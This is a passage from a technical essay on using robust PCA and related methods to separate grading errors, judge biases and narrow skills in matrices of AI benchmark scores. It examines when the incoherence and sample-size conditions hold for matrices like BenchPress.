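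Faults also cluster by benchmark. A wrong answer key affects every model in the column, though mostly by a similar amount. A prompt can cause large errors for some models and small ones for others. The CyberMetric prompt asks models to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", and four of the ten models copied the X, continued the instruction or returned nothing. Their scores were 69 to 91 points too low, while the other six were off by at most 6 points. Faults also recur across benchmarks that share code. GPT-OSS lost between 55 and 65 points on each of the five RedSage-Bench tasks, and Gemma-4 lost between 40 and 45.

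Large grading errors are rarer for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together have one error above 20 points in 38 cells, which is close to what PCP assumes. Matrices of developers' own results, such as the one in Zeng and Papailiopoulos, consist largely of such models, and a developer would also notice if its new model scored 0.3%. But two models are a small sample, and Berriche and colleagues warn that the failure rates they report are specific to cybersecurity.

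### Which clusters PCP can remove

The optimality proof for PCP limits the size of a cluster of errors. Suppose that a fault lowers the scores of *a* models on *b* benchmarks in an otherwise correct, complete matrix. For the true split to be optimal, the matrix *Q* in the proof must equal −λ in each of the *ab* faulty cells. The largest singular value of that block, λ√(*ab*), cannot exceed 1, so with the usual λ, *ab* can be no larger than the larger dimension of the score matrix.

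In an 84-by-133 matrix, a fault that ten models share on 13 benchmarks covers 130 cells and is just inside the limit. If the fault extends to a 14th benchmark, PCP cannot put all of it in S, so at least some of it enters L as a false factor. PCP can also fail to separate smaller clusters if they resemble the true factors.

In the earlier 9-by-9 example, where every correct score is 60, PCP failed when four zeros fell in one column. It also fails when extraction code gives one model a 0 on four benchmarks. Many solutions then tie for the lowest value of PCP's objective. They all keep the other eight models' scores at 60, but none gives the right errors for the ninth model.

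| Estimated errors for the misread model | Four wrong scores | Five correct scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True errors | −60 | 0 |
| PCP | between −19 and 0 | between +22 and +41 |
| Outlier pursuit | −23 | +37 |
| Absolute error, with loadings from the other models | −60 | 0 |

PCP always assigns larger errors to the five correct scores than to the four wrong ones. An auditor who regraded the cells with the largest errors in S would therefore check the five correct scores before any of the wrong ones. An audit should treat several large entries in one row as a warning about the model as a whole, and should check scores with both positive and negative errors.

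Outlier pursuit, the method in the third row, makes this explicit by penalising whole rows. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, solve

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ Σᵢ‖Cᵢ‖ subject to L + C = Y

where Cᵢ is the row of errors for model i and ‖Cᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squares. (They arrange the data with one column per case, so this is their program turned on its side.) Under the l1 norm, an error adds the same penalty wherever it occurs. Here a second error in a row that already has one adds less than the same error in a clean row, so the program prefers to concentrate the errors in a few rows.

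Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi prove that the program finds the exact space of factors and identifies the corrupted rows if the share γ of such rows satisfies

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr)

for a suitable λ. The errors in those rows can be anything, as long as they take the row outside the pattern of the true factors. The factors must be spread evenly over the models, but the theorem makes no such demand for benchmarks. With 84 models, it allows five corrupted rows for one perfectly even factor and three for two. If every cell also has small noise, the constant 9/121 shrinks to 9/1024, which does not allow even one corrupted row in 84. As with PCP, the method may well work beyond what the theorem guarantees. In the nine-model example, one row in nine is also outside the limit, yet outlier pursuit flags the right model and leaves the other eight at 60.

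Outlier pursuit cannot repair the row it flags. It puts all nine of the misread model's scores at about 23 in L. The remedy in the last row of the table takes the loadings from the other models, then fits the flagged model's ability by minimizing absolute error. This returns −60 for the four wrong scores because they carry less than half of the total loading. It would not have worked for Gemma-4, which had large errors on 16 of 19 tasks. If a fault lowered all of a model's scores by the same proportion, the row would still fit the pattern perfectly and no method could flag it.

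### Biases that LLM judges share

Language models that grade other models' answers create a different kind of dependence between errors. Suppose one judge prefers long answers and grades several benchmarks. Its error in each cell will be roughly the graded model's wordiness times the benchmark's sensitivity to length. This product has the same form as an ability times a loading, so PCP would treat it as a capability.

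Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels per pair. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so nine judges are worth 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases. The three most correlated pairs of judges came from different developers, so mixing developers is no cure.

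Repeated votes from one judge are worth even less. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 among votes in juries made up of a single Qwen3 model. By the same formula, nine such votes are worth fewer than 1.1 independent votes. Better judges may not solve the problem. The stronger judges that Yang and colleagues tested had smaller individual biases, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

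Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to estimate the shared biases and remove them. Their data are a table with one row per answer and one column per judge. They assume that each judge's score depends on the answer's true quality, on hidden confounders such as a taste for long answers, and on direct links between some pairs of judges. The method works on the precision matrix Θ, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. For Gaussian scores, an entry of Θ is zero if two judges have nothing in common beyond what the other judges' scores already reveal. Hidden factors fill the matrix with non-zero entries, and they do so in a low-rank pattern:

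Θ = S − L

S contains the direct links and is sparse if most pairs of judges have none. The rank of L is the number of hidden factors, counting quality as one. CARE estimates both parts by solving

minimise ½‖Θ̂ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖∗)

where Θ̂ is the precision matrix from the data and γ and τ are weights. The norms are the same as in PCP, but the parts mean something else. PCP treats L as the truth and S as the error. In CARE, L contains both the truth and the shared biases, so the method still has to decide which hidden factor is quality.

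By default, it takes the factor with the largest eigenvalue in L, on the grounds that judges agree about quality more than about anything else. This rule can fail when judges respond strongly to something other than quality, such as length. Suppose ten judges respond to quality with a strength of 1, while five of them favour long answers with a strength of b and the other five favour short answers equally strongly. Quality, length and each judge's own noise all have a variance of 1. The eigenvalue for quality is then 10/11, or 0.91, and the one for length is 10b²/(1 + 10b²). With b = 0.5, the length eigenvalue is 0.71 and the rule picks quality, but with b = 1.2 it is 0.94 and the rule picks length.

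If all ten judges favoured long answers equally, quality and length would merge into one factor, and the scores alone would not be enough to separate them. For doubtful cases, Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest either using a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor spread most evenly over the judges. The second option would not help against a bias that all the judges share.

A second version of the method, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It uses S to sort the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then averages the products of three scores, one from each group, to infer how the judges behave for each combination of quality and confounder. These averages contain information that the covariances lack, but they are zero for Gaussian scores, so the first version cannot use them.

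Zhao, Shin and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. The headline improvement of 26.8% is relative to a majority vote, and the improvement over the best rival on each dataset ranges from 3% to 25%. On the six datasets with verdicts or preferences, one of its two versions was the most accurate on five. However, on one of those datasets the first version was the worst of all nine methods, with 54.3% accuracy against 62.6% for a majority vote, so someone without correct labels might not know which version to trust.

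Tests with deliberate biases are more encouraging. Adding a fake citation to answers moved CARE's ratings by 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for a plain average. Judges also graded wrong answers that consisted only of a phrase such as "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted that phrase 67% of the time. CARE-Tensor never accepted it, but did accept some of the other phrases 37% to 50% of the time.

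Kohli argues that methods like CARE cannot make up for the shortage of independent votes. The standard methods Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. But Kohli did not test CARE, and the two studies used different judges and tasks, so the disagreement is unresolved. A benchmark that kept several judges' ratings of every answer could apply CARE first and then run PCP on the adjusted scores. Most score matrices contain only the final average, so CARE cannot be applied to them.

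Human raters might also share biases, but the evidence is thin. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That estimate assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that the majority's label is correct, so it misses any mistake that most people make. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, divide a model's errors into those caused by an ambiguous task and those caused by the model. Their formula uses only the two error rates, so it assumes shared error rather than measuring it. If people and the model are each wrong on 20% of items, it attributes half of the model's errors to the task, whether or not they were wrong on the same items.

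### Paired scores for a whole matrix

Paired scores for a whole matrix would settle most of these questions. Each cell would need its recorded score and a second score for the same answers from a checked grader, so that any difference between the two is grading error. Hasan and Lwowski have released stored answers for their 40 combinations of model and benchmark, which is a start, but five models are too few to test a low-rank method.

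With a larger set, the distribution of the differences would show how heavy the tails are, and their medians by row and by column would show where errors lean in one direction. To test independence, researchers could count the large errors in each row and column and compare the counts with those in randomly shuffled copies of the table. They could also run PCP and outlier pursuit on the recorded scores and compare the estimated errors with the real ones, cell by cell.

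The matrix should include popular frontier models as well as the small open models in which auditors have found most faults. If large errors affect one frontier score in 38, as they did for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 paired scores would contain about 26 large errors. That should be enough to reveal strong clustering, but not to estimate the error rate of any single benchmark.

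## Whether incoherence holds for models and benchmarks

PCP can give the wrong split even if the grading is perfect, because a real capability may be so narrow that it looks like a few scattered errors. The incoherence condition rules this out by requiring that no factor in the score matrix rest on only a few benchmarks or a few models.

### Incoherence in evaluation terms

If a factor affects b of the 133 benchmarks in the BenchPress matrix equally and doesn't affect the others, its μ for benchmarks is 133/b. The categories in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's catalogue give a rough idea of how large b could be.

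| Benchmarks that the factor affects | μ for benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| All 133 | 1 |
| The 26 on agents and tool use | 5.1 |
| The 23 on mathematics | 5.8 |
| The 9 on long context | 14.8 |
| The 4 on science | 33 |
| One | 133 |

In the same way, a factor confined to k of the 84 models has a μ for models of 84/k.

When there is one factor and no errors, PCP keeps the whole factor in L if the product of μ for models and μ for benchmarks is below 84, the smaller dimension of the matrix. In this case, the zero matrix can serve as the certificate W if every cell of UVᵀ is below λ, which is 1/√133 = 0.087. The largest cell is the square root of (μ for models × μ for benchmarks)/(84 × 133), which is below λ when the product of the two μ values is below 84. Grading errors lower this limit.

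### The general factor across benchmarks

The loadings of the 133 benchmarks on the first BenchPress factor range from 0.042 to 0.097. If the factor were perfectly even, every loading would be 0.087. The largest loading gives a μ for benchmarks of 133 × 0.097² = 1.25, close to the ideal of 1.

This figure is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos took the loadings from a completed matrix with standardised columns. Standardising gives every benchmark the same variance, so μ is the largest share of any benchmark's variance that the factor explains, divided by the average share. The largest share cannot exceed 100%, so a factor that explains 80% on average cannot have a μ above 1.25, whatever the benchmarks measure. Completion evens out the loadings further, because a benchmark with only eight reported scores gets its other 76 from the fitted factors, which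 contain little that is specific to that benchmark.

Reported scores give some independent support. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only those, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the first factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.73, the first factor would weight every benchmark equally and explain 75% of the variance. The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 suggests that real benchmarks are not very far from this. However, Epoch AI warns that sparse data covering many years inflates such correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

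A median can also hide a few isolated benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for each benchmark's closest neighbour, the one whose scores best predict its own, and found one with an absolute correlation of at least 0.85 for 127 of 132 benchmarks. But some of these pairs have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach 0.85 about 7% of the time, and the best of 50 independent candidates would reach it 97% of the time. The five benchmarks without such a neighbour are more informative. They include a safety suite (whose strongest correlation is 0.62), the long-context test MRCR v1 (0.68) and the document-reading test OmniDocBench 1.5 (0.82), all three of which are also among the five benchmarks with the lowest loadings on the first factor.

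### The general factor across models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos name the models at each end of the first factor but do not give their factor scores, so we can only calculate μ for plausible cases. If the factor scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over n models, a model with score z has an entry of z/√n in U. The μ for models is n times the largest squared entry, which equals the largest z². If the most extreme model is three standard deviations from the mean, μ is 9.

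Perfect evenness would be strange, because half the models would have to be equally strong and the other half equally weak. Abilities spaced evenly from weakest to strongest give a μ of about 3. If the abilities of 84 models follow a bell curve, the most extreme one is typically about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, so μ is about 7.

All of these values are low enough for the general factor. Even a μ of 9 for models, multiplied by 1.25 for benchmarks, gives about 11, far below the limit of 84. One model would have to be more than eight standard deviations from the mean to reach the limit.

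Very weak models are a greater threat to the smaller factors. The BenchPress models range from one billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. Two of the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, are among the five lowest models on both the first and second factors. If a few tiny models account for much of the second factor's size, it may carry little information about the others.

Highly specialised models cause a different problem. If only one model has a particular strength, μ for models is 84, so the product reaches the limit even if the strength shows on every benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress cannot reliably predict a model whose profile has no close neighbour in the matrix. Prediction errors rose when they removed every model that correlated at 0.95 or more with the target. Such isolated models seem to be a minority, since the typical percentage error was below 15%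 for 74 of the 84 models.

### Weighing factors against errors

The limit of 84 assumes that there are no errors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a condition that includes them and does not require them to be in random places. Let d be the largest number of wrong cells in any row or column, and let inc be the length of the longest row of U or V. PCP recovers the truth for a suitable λ if

d × inc < 1/12.

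For an n-by-n matrix of rank r, inc is √(μr/n), where μ is the larger of the values for models and benchmarks. Under the condition, if a grading fault affects twice as many models on one benchmark, the factors must be spread evenly enough to halve inc. With μ and r fixed, this requires four times as many models and benchmarks.

The condition is very strict for real score matrices. With 84 models, inc is at least √(1/84) = 0.109, which exceeds 1/12 = 0.083, so the condition does not allow a single wrong cell, even with one perfectly even factor. Allowing one wrong cell would take more than 144 models and more than 144 benchmarks, or more than 1,008 of each if μ is 7.

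The 1/12 comes from a sharper theorem, which guarantees recovery for a suitable λ if the product of two quantities is below 1/6. The first, ξ, is defined using the matrices Uxᵀ + yVᵀ from the optimality proof. It is the largest absolute value a cell can have in such a matrix when the matrix's largest singular value is at most 1. The second is the largest singular value possible for a matrix that is zero outside the wrong cells and has no cell above 1 in absolute value. With one wrong cell, the second quantity is 1. For a perfectly even factor in an 84-by-133 matrix, ξ is at least 0.19, so the product exceeds 1/6 and this condition fails too.

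PCP does much better than the condition guarantees. The kind of certificate used for the 9-by-9 example also works for one wrong cell in an 84-by-133 matrix with a perfectly even factor, so PCP removes that error exactly. Failing the condition is therefore no evidence that PCP fails. Candès and colleagues also note that the share of wrong cells the condition permits shrinks towards zero as the matrix grows. Hsu and colleagues avoid this with a condition that permits a fixed share if the errors are spread out.

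Chandrasekaran and colleagues also prove that the product of the two quantities for the same matrix is at least 1, so a matrix cannot be both well-spread structure and well-scattered error. A matrix with one non-zero cell has the highest possible ξ, so by this measure it is as far from structure as a matrix can be, even if the score in that cell reflects a genuine ability.

### The second factor

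The second factor is harder to assess because Zeng and Papailiopoulos name the five benchmarks at each end but do not give the loadings. If the factor loaded equally on those ten benchmarks and no others, its μ for benchmarks would be 13. If it loaded equally on all 79 benchmarks in the areas it separates (long context, coding, agents and mathematics), μ would be 1.7.

The first factor's loadings don't show whether incoherence holds. If two factors explained all the variance in a standardised matrix, the benchmarks that load least on the first factor would load most strongly, positively or negatively, on the second. The five with the lowest loadings on the first are OmniDocBench 1.5, FACTS Grounding, the safety suite, MathArena Apex and MRCR v1, but only MRCR v1 has one of the highest or lowest loadings on the second. Either the other four have variation of their own that neither factor explains,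 or their completed scores vary unusually little.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives loadings for a different matrix. It converts scores to logits, fills in each missing score from the five nearest neighbours and applies PCA. The first component explains about half of the variance. The second is borderline when compared with components of random data of the same shape, and the rest look like noise.

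| Kind of task | Largest loadings on the second component |
| --- | --- |
| Agent tasks | The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35), Factorio Learning Environment (0.33) |
| Vision | VideoMME (−0.35), VPCT (−0.28) |
| Advanced mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26) |

Models high on this component are better at agent tasks than their overall strength would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all Claude models and the bottom five are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are mostly other Claude models, using those neighbours to fill in its missing scores may have strengthened the pattern.

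These seven benchmarks hold 81% of the second component's squared loadings, whereas it takes 12 benchmarks to reach 80% for the first. The largest loading is 0.42 on the second component and 0.30 on the first, so the second component's μ for benchmarks is about twice the first's. The exact values depend on how many benchmarks were analyzed, which is at least the 18 named in the two lists of loadings and at most the 39 in the original data. That puts μ between 3.2 and 6.9 for the second component and between 1.6 and 3.5 for the first.

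Whether PCP would keep the second component depends on the models' scores, which Epoch AI does not list. With n models and no more than n benchmarks, λ is 1/√n. A model z standard deviations from the mean has a cell of up to 0.42z/√n in UVᵀ, which stays below λ only if z is less than 1/0.42, or about 2.4. If the scores of 50 models follow a bell curve, the most extreme is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The component is therefore borderline for PCP, as it is in the comparison with random data. For the most extreme models, PCP might put part of a real difference on The Agent Company into S.

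Epoch AI uses the second component to discuss why one factor dominates benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer that improves it improves at all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers must invest in each one, but scores still rise together because customers want all of them. Epoch AI regards the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. This matters for incoherence because a developer in a contingent world can train one ability without the others, so narrow factors should be common.

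### What happens to a narrow skill

Suppose nine models take nine benchmarks and differ in only one way, which is that k of them gain c points on one benchmark. After subtracting the scores they have in common, the matrix holds c in k cells of one column and zeros elsewhere. Its only singular value is c√k, so treating the gain as structure adds c√k to PCP's objective. With λ = 1/3, treating it as error adds ck/3. For a gain of 30 points, the penalties are:

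| Models with the skill | Penalty as structure | Penalty as error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 42.4 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 |
| 8 | 84.9 | 80 |
| 9 | 90 | 90 |

PCP puts the skill in S for every k below 9. No mixture of structure and error does better. The proof uses a matrix Q with 1/3 in the k cells and zeros elsewhere, whose largest singular value, √k/3, is below 1. The size of the gain doesn't matter, so PCP treats a model that jumps from 5% to 95% the same way as one that gains 5 points.

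In an 84-by-133 matrix, PCP cannot recover a skill that only one benchmark measures, even if all 84 models differ in it. Such a skill appears as a pattern of gains and losses in a single column. The penalty for putting that pattern in L is its nuclear norm, which for a single column is the square root of the sum of squares. The penalty for putting it in S is the sum of absolute values multiplied by 1/√133. With 84 entries, that sum is at most √84 times the nuclear norm, so the penalty for S is at most √(84/133), or 79%, of the penalty for L.

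When a skill raises scores equally in a block of models and benchmarks, treating the increase as capability structure gives a lower penalty than treating it as grading error only if the block has more than 133 cells.

| Models with the skill | Benchmarks needed |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 7 |
| 42 | 4 |

The same threshold limits the clusters of grading faults that PCP can remove. Any λ that keeps smaller skills in L also keeps smaller shared faults there.

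New and dangerous abilities are likely to begin as narrow skills. The first model that can reliably exploit software vulnerabilities might show this on a single test, such as CyberGym, which is in the BenchPress matrix, before any other model can do it. If the model scores 80% when 20% would be expected from its other results, L will contain a value near 20, and anyone who used L as a table of cleaned scores would miss the new ability.

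The danger comes mainly from how people use the output. The same score produces an entry of about +60 in S, so an auditor who checks the largest entries would look at it early. Auditors should therefore check large positive entries on tests of dangerous abilities first, and nobody should publish L in place of the recorded scores. Other low-rank methods have the same weakness. A one-number capability index also predicts about 20% for this model, and BenchPress would too if the score were missing.

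Prediction intervals would not solve the problem. In *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that the assumptions behind robust PCA often fail in practice, and they build intervals that do not depend on incoherence. Their method sets aside some observed cells, fits the others with any robust method, and removes the set-aside cells that look corrupted. It then makes the intervals wide enough to cover a chosen share of the remaining set-aside cells. But the guarantee is for average coverage over the missing cells, so 90% intervals could miss every narrow skill if such skills affect fewer than 10% of those cells. The removal step could also discard the cells that would have revealed a narrow skill. The intervals are more useful for showing where L is uncertain, as Yuan and colleagues do with images of faces.

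### Remedies and what they assume

Evaluators can measure each important skill with several benchmarks. The table above shows how many they need in a matrix of BenchPress's size. A smaller matrix needs fewer, because λ depends on the larger dimension. With 20 models and 20 benchmarks, a skill that four models share adds less to the objective as structure than as error once six benchmarks measure it. The benchmarks must measure the same skill without sharing a judge or extraction code, because a single fault in shared code or a shared judge could look like a skill. They also must not be near-copies, since with enough versions of one mathematics contest, a knack for that contest would look like a capability.

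Dropping extreme models lowers the μ for models, but not by much. If abilities follow a bell curve, removing every model more than two standard deviations from the mean discards about 5% of the models and lowers μ from about 7 to at most 5.2. Removing the weaker half doesn't help, because the spread of the remaining models also shrinks and μ stays near 7. Dropping extreme models also assumes that they provide no information about the others, which is wrong if an extreme model is the first to have a new ability.

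Dropping weak models also weakens the general factor. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measures effective dimensionality, which is 1 if one factor explains everything and equals the number of benchmarks if they are unrelated. On 12 benchmarks, it rose from 2.11 for all 295 models to 4.80 for the stronger half. Wang interprets such increases as further dimensions becoming visible among strong models, but selection alone produces most of the rise. If one factor gave every pair of benchmarks the same correlation, and scores followed a bell curve, keeping the top half by average score would raise the measure from 2.11 to about 4.5. On the other two leaderboards in Wang's comparison, the same calculation gives a larger increase than Wang found. So although the general factor stands out much less clearly once the weak models are gone, these results don't show that strong models have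 more separate abilities.

We can make PCP less likely to treat trusted scores as errors by replacing λ|Sᵢⱼ| with λwᵢⱼ|Sᵢⱼ| and giving those scores a larger weight w. If k models in an 84-by-133 matrix share a skill that appears on only one benchmark, w must exceed √(133/k) for the skill to incur a smaller penalty in L than in S. That threshold is 11.5 for one model and 5.8 for four. An infinite weight forces L to reproduce the score exactly, which is a sensible way to record that an auditor has checked the answers. Without it, PCP would put a confirmed ability back into S every time someone refitted the matrix. This remedy assumes that the trusted scores are correct, and the recovery theorem does not cover it because the theorem uses one λ for all cells.

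Changing λ for the whole matrix requires no list of trusted scores. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest solving the program for many values of λ and looking for a range over which the answer hardly changes. For narrow skills, the values at which the answer changes are also useful, because an isolated block of m equal gains moves from S to L when λ rises above 1/√m. This threshold is 1 for a single cell, 0.5 for four cells and 0.2 for 25. An entry that leaves S at a small λ is therefore probably part of a larger pattern, which may be a skill or a shared fault.

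### Where the condition holds

| Factor | μ for benchmarks | μ for models | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General capability, BenchPress | 1.25, after completion and standardising | Unpublished; about 7 for a bell curve | Supported for benchmarks, probable for models |
| Second factor, BenchPress | Unpublished; 1.7 to 13 in the cases above | Unpublished | Unmeasured |
| Second component, Epoch AI | 3.2 to 6.9 | Unpublished; must be below 5.7 | Borderline |
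| A skill that one benchmark measures | 133 in a matrix of BenchPress's size | At least 1 | Fails |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos have released their scores and code, so anyone could easily obtain the unpublished values by computing both factors' loadings and model scores. The calculation would be most informative on blocks of the matrix without missing cells, because completion cannot even out the loadings there, but those blocks are small.

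## Whether the matrices are large and complete enough

PCP may fail on a small score matrix even if the factors are perfectly spread. The theorems contain constants that nobody has calculated, and they are most useful for matrices with thousands of rows and either no empty cells or randomly placed ones. The BenchPress matrix has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and 76.7% of its cells are empty.

### The theorems at 84 by 133

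The theorem of Candès and colleagues allows a rank of at most ρᵣ × 84/(μ(log 133)²). This limit is 2.8ρᵣ when μ = 1.25, the value for the benchmarks' loadings on the first factor. The theorem therefore covers two factors only if the constant ρᵣ is at least 0.71, and ρᵣ is probably much smaller. The proof also requires that fewer than 0.4% of cells be wrong, which is 43 cells here.

The figure of 2.8 is also too high, because it leaves out μ for the models. If that μ is about 7, the third incoherence inequality requires a μ of at least 7 × 1.25 = 8.75 for the whole matrix. The limit on rank then falls to 0.4ρᵣ.

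The guarantee for BPCP, the version for errors in every cell, is even less informative at this size. Its bound on the mean squared error is an unspecified constant times the larger of two terms, and the theorem requires μ to exceed log N. If the columns have a standard deviation of 1 and the cap α is 3, the larger term is μ^(11/3)r³/N^(1/3). Setting μ = log N gives these values:

| N | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
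| --- | --- | --- |
| 84 | 54 | 430 |
| 200 | 77 | 620 |
| 60,000 | 168 | 1,350 |
| 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | 8 |

Estimating zero for every cell would give a mean squared error of about 1. The rank-1 expression rises until N is about 60,000 and falls below 1 only when log N is near 41. Small matrices do so badly because the proof needs the share δ of cells with very small errors to be close to zero, and it sets δ in proportion to μr/N^(1/3). With N = 84 and one factor, μr/N^(1/3) is 1.01, or slightly more than all the cells.

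The bound is too loose to be useful, but this does not show that the estimator fails. In Bai and Feng's simulations with N = 200 and rank 1, the expression is 77, while the measured error was 0.046. They warn that the estimator may perform poorly in finite samples if the rank is relatively high, and their condition on the rank at N = 84 is 0.06 times an unspecified constant.

### PCP on 100-by-80 matrices

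Simulations are a better guide at this size. Gong and colleagues measured PCP's success rate on random 100-by-80 matrices as they varied the rank and the share of corrupted cells. They tried 100 matrices at each setting and counted a recovery as successful if the relative error in L was at most 0.001.

For ranks 1 to 3, the certificate from the optimality proof gives a rough estimate of the share of wrong cells at which PCP should stop working. This estimate is a calculation, not one of their results. If a share ρ of the cells are wrong, with random positions and signs, the largest singular value of the matrix of error signs is about √ρ(√100 + √80). Multiplied by λ = 1/√100, this must stay below 1, so ρ must be below about 28%. The corrections for one to three factors are small, though they lower the limit somewhat as the rank rises. For a complete 84-by-133 matrix, the same calculation gives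 31%.

The two strongest models in the cybersecurity audit had large errors in one score out of 38, far below this limit. Across all ten models, the share was 24%, which is uncomfortably close to it. Both the simulation and the calculation also cover only the easiest case, a complete matrix with scattered errors and no sampling noise.

### Sampling error and grading errors together

Stable PCP allows for noise by relaxing the constraint:

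minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to ‖Y − L − S‖ ≤ δ

Here ‖Y − L − S‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and δ is now the total size of the noise. The earlier figure of 500 points left out the constant 8√5 in the bound that Zhou and colleagues prove. Including it makes the bound even looser, at about 9,000 points.

The method did far better in their simulations than their analysis guarantees. With 200-by-200 matrices of rank 10 and 20% of cells corrupted, the typical error was about twice that of an oracle, a least-squares fit that knows which cells are wrong and which patterns the factors follow. They conclude that their analysis overstates the error by a factor of n.

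The oracle's typical error is roughly the noise multiplied by the square root of the ratio of free parameters to usable scores. A rank-2 matrix of BenchPress's size has 430 free parameters. With 5 points of noise, the oracle's error would be about 1 point if all 11,172 cells were filled, and about 2 points with 2,604 scores in random positions. If stable PCP were again twice as inaccurate as the oracle, its error in the second case would be about 4 points, and a 40-point grading error would still be easy to see.

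A much sharper theorem comes from Chen, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Robust PCA*. It covers noise, large errors and missing cells together. In the letters used for the robust logistic model above (theirs are the other way round), the program is

minimise ½ Σ (Yᵢⱼ − Lᵢⱼ − Sᵢⱼ)² + τ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁

where the sum covers only the reported scores. Solving for S first turns this into Huber loss with a threshold of λ, plus a nuclear-norm penalty, so it is the combination that Wong and Lee proposed. The theorem assumes that:

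- L is incoherent.
- Every cell has the same chance p of being reported, independently of the others.
- Every reported score has the same chance of containing a large error, and the error is equally likely to be positive or negative.
- The sampling errors are independent, symmetric and thin-tailed.
- The noise is small compared with the weakest factor.
- The share of large errors is at most a constant divided by log n₁, where n₁ is the larger dimension.
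- There are at least a constant times n₁(log n₁)⁶ reported scores.

For an n-by-n matrix with a few even factors of similar strength, the typical error in L is then at most a constant times σ/√(np), where σ is the size of the noise. No method can improve on this rate, even one given the locations of the large errors. The theorem also limits the error in every cell to a constant times σ√(log n/(np)), while Bai and Feng's theorem gives no limit for individual cells.

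BenchPress falls far short of the last condition. With n₁ = 133, n₁(log n₁)⁶ is 1.8 million, but the matrix has only 2,604 scores, and filling every cell would not be enough. If the constant were 1, a complete square matrix would need about 24 million rows to meet the condition. The required number of scores also rises when the factors differ in strength, by a hundredfold if the first factor explains ten times as much variance as the second.

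Chen and colleagues ran simulations far outside this range, with 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of rank 5 and 20% of the cells filled. Those 200,000 scores are about 1/540 of the number the condition requires with a constant of 1. The method worked across a range of error shares, and ranks from 5 to 20 gave nearly the same curves when the share of filled cells rose with the rank.

Wang and Fan's Huber method requires far fewer scores when the rank is fixed. Their theorem requires a constant times n(log n)² scores for an n-by-n matrix. Without the constant, that is about 3,200 scores for n = 133. BenchPress has close to that many, but the constant has to be "large enough" and the theorem also assumes that the gaps are random.

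### When large errors mostly lower scores

The assumption of random signs is a more serious obstacle, because 45 of the 46 largest errors in the cybersecurity audit lowered the score. Chen and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which a small share of cells all contain the same positive error, a few times larger than the noise. Averaged over the whole matrix, these errors form a constant matrix, which has rank 1, so the program puts the average in L and treats the rest as noise.

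Larger errors are less damaging, but part of each one still affects L. Chen and colleagues set λ = 2σ√(log n) in their simulations. With 5 points of noise and n = 84, the threshold is 21 points. Suppose faults lower 10% of scores by 40 points. S absorbs only the part of each error beyond the threshold, so each faulty score still affects the fit as much as a 21-point error would. In a large, complete matrix, this would lower L by about 2.3 points everywhere, compared with about 0.7 points under absolute error. A uniform shift does not change the ranking of models, but the ranking can change if the shift is larger on some benchmarks than on others.

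A threshold of 21 points, about three times the usual one for Huber loss, also means that many faults never enter S at all.

### How few scores there are

The number of scores per free parameter allows a fairer comparison with the simulations than the number of rows does.

| | Size | Cells filled | Rank | Scores per free parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and Feng, smallest case | 200 × 200 | 100% | 1 to 5 | 100 to 20 |
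| Zhou and colleagues | 200 × 200 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 × 1,000 | 20% | 5 | 20 |
| A complete matrix of the size in Gong and colleagues | 100 × 80 | 100% | 2 | 22 |
| BenchPress | 84 × 133 | 23.3% | 2 | 6 |

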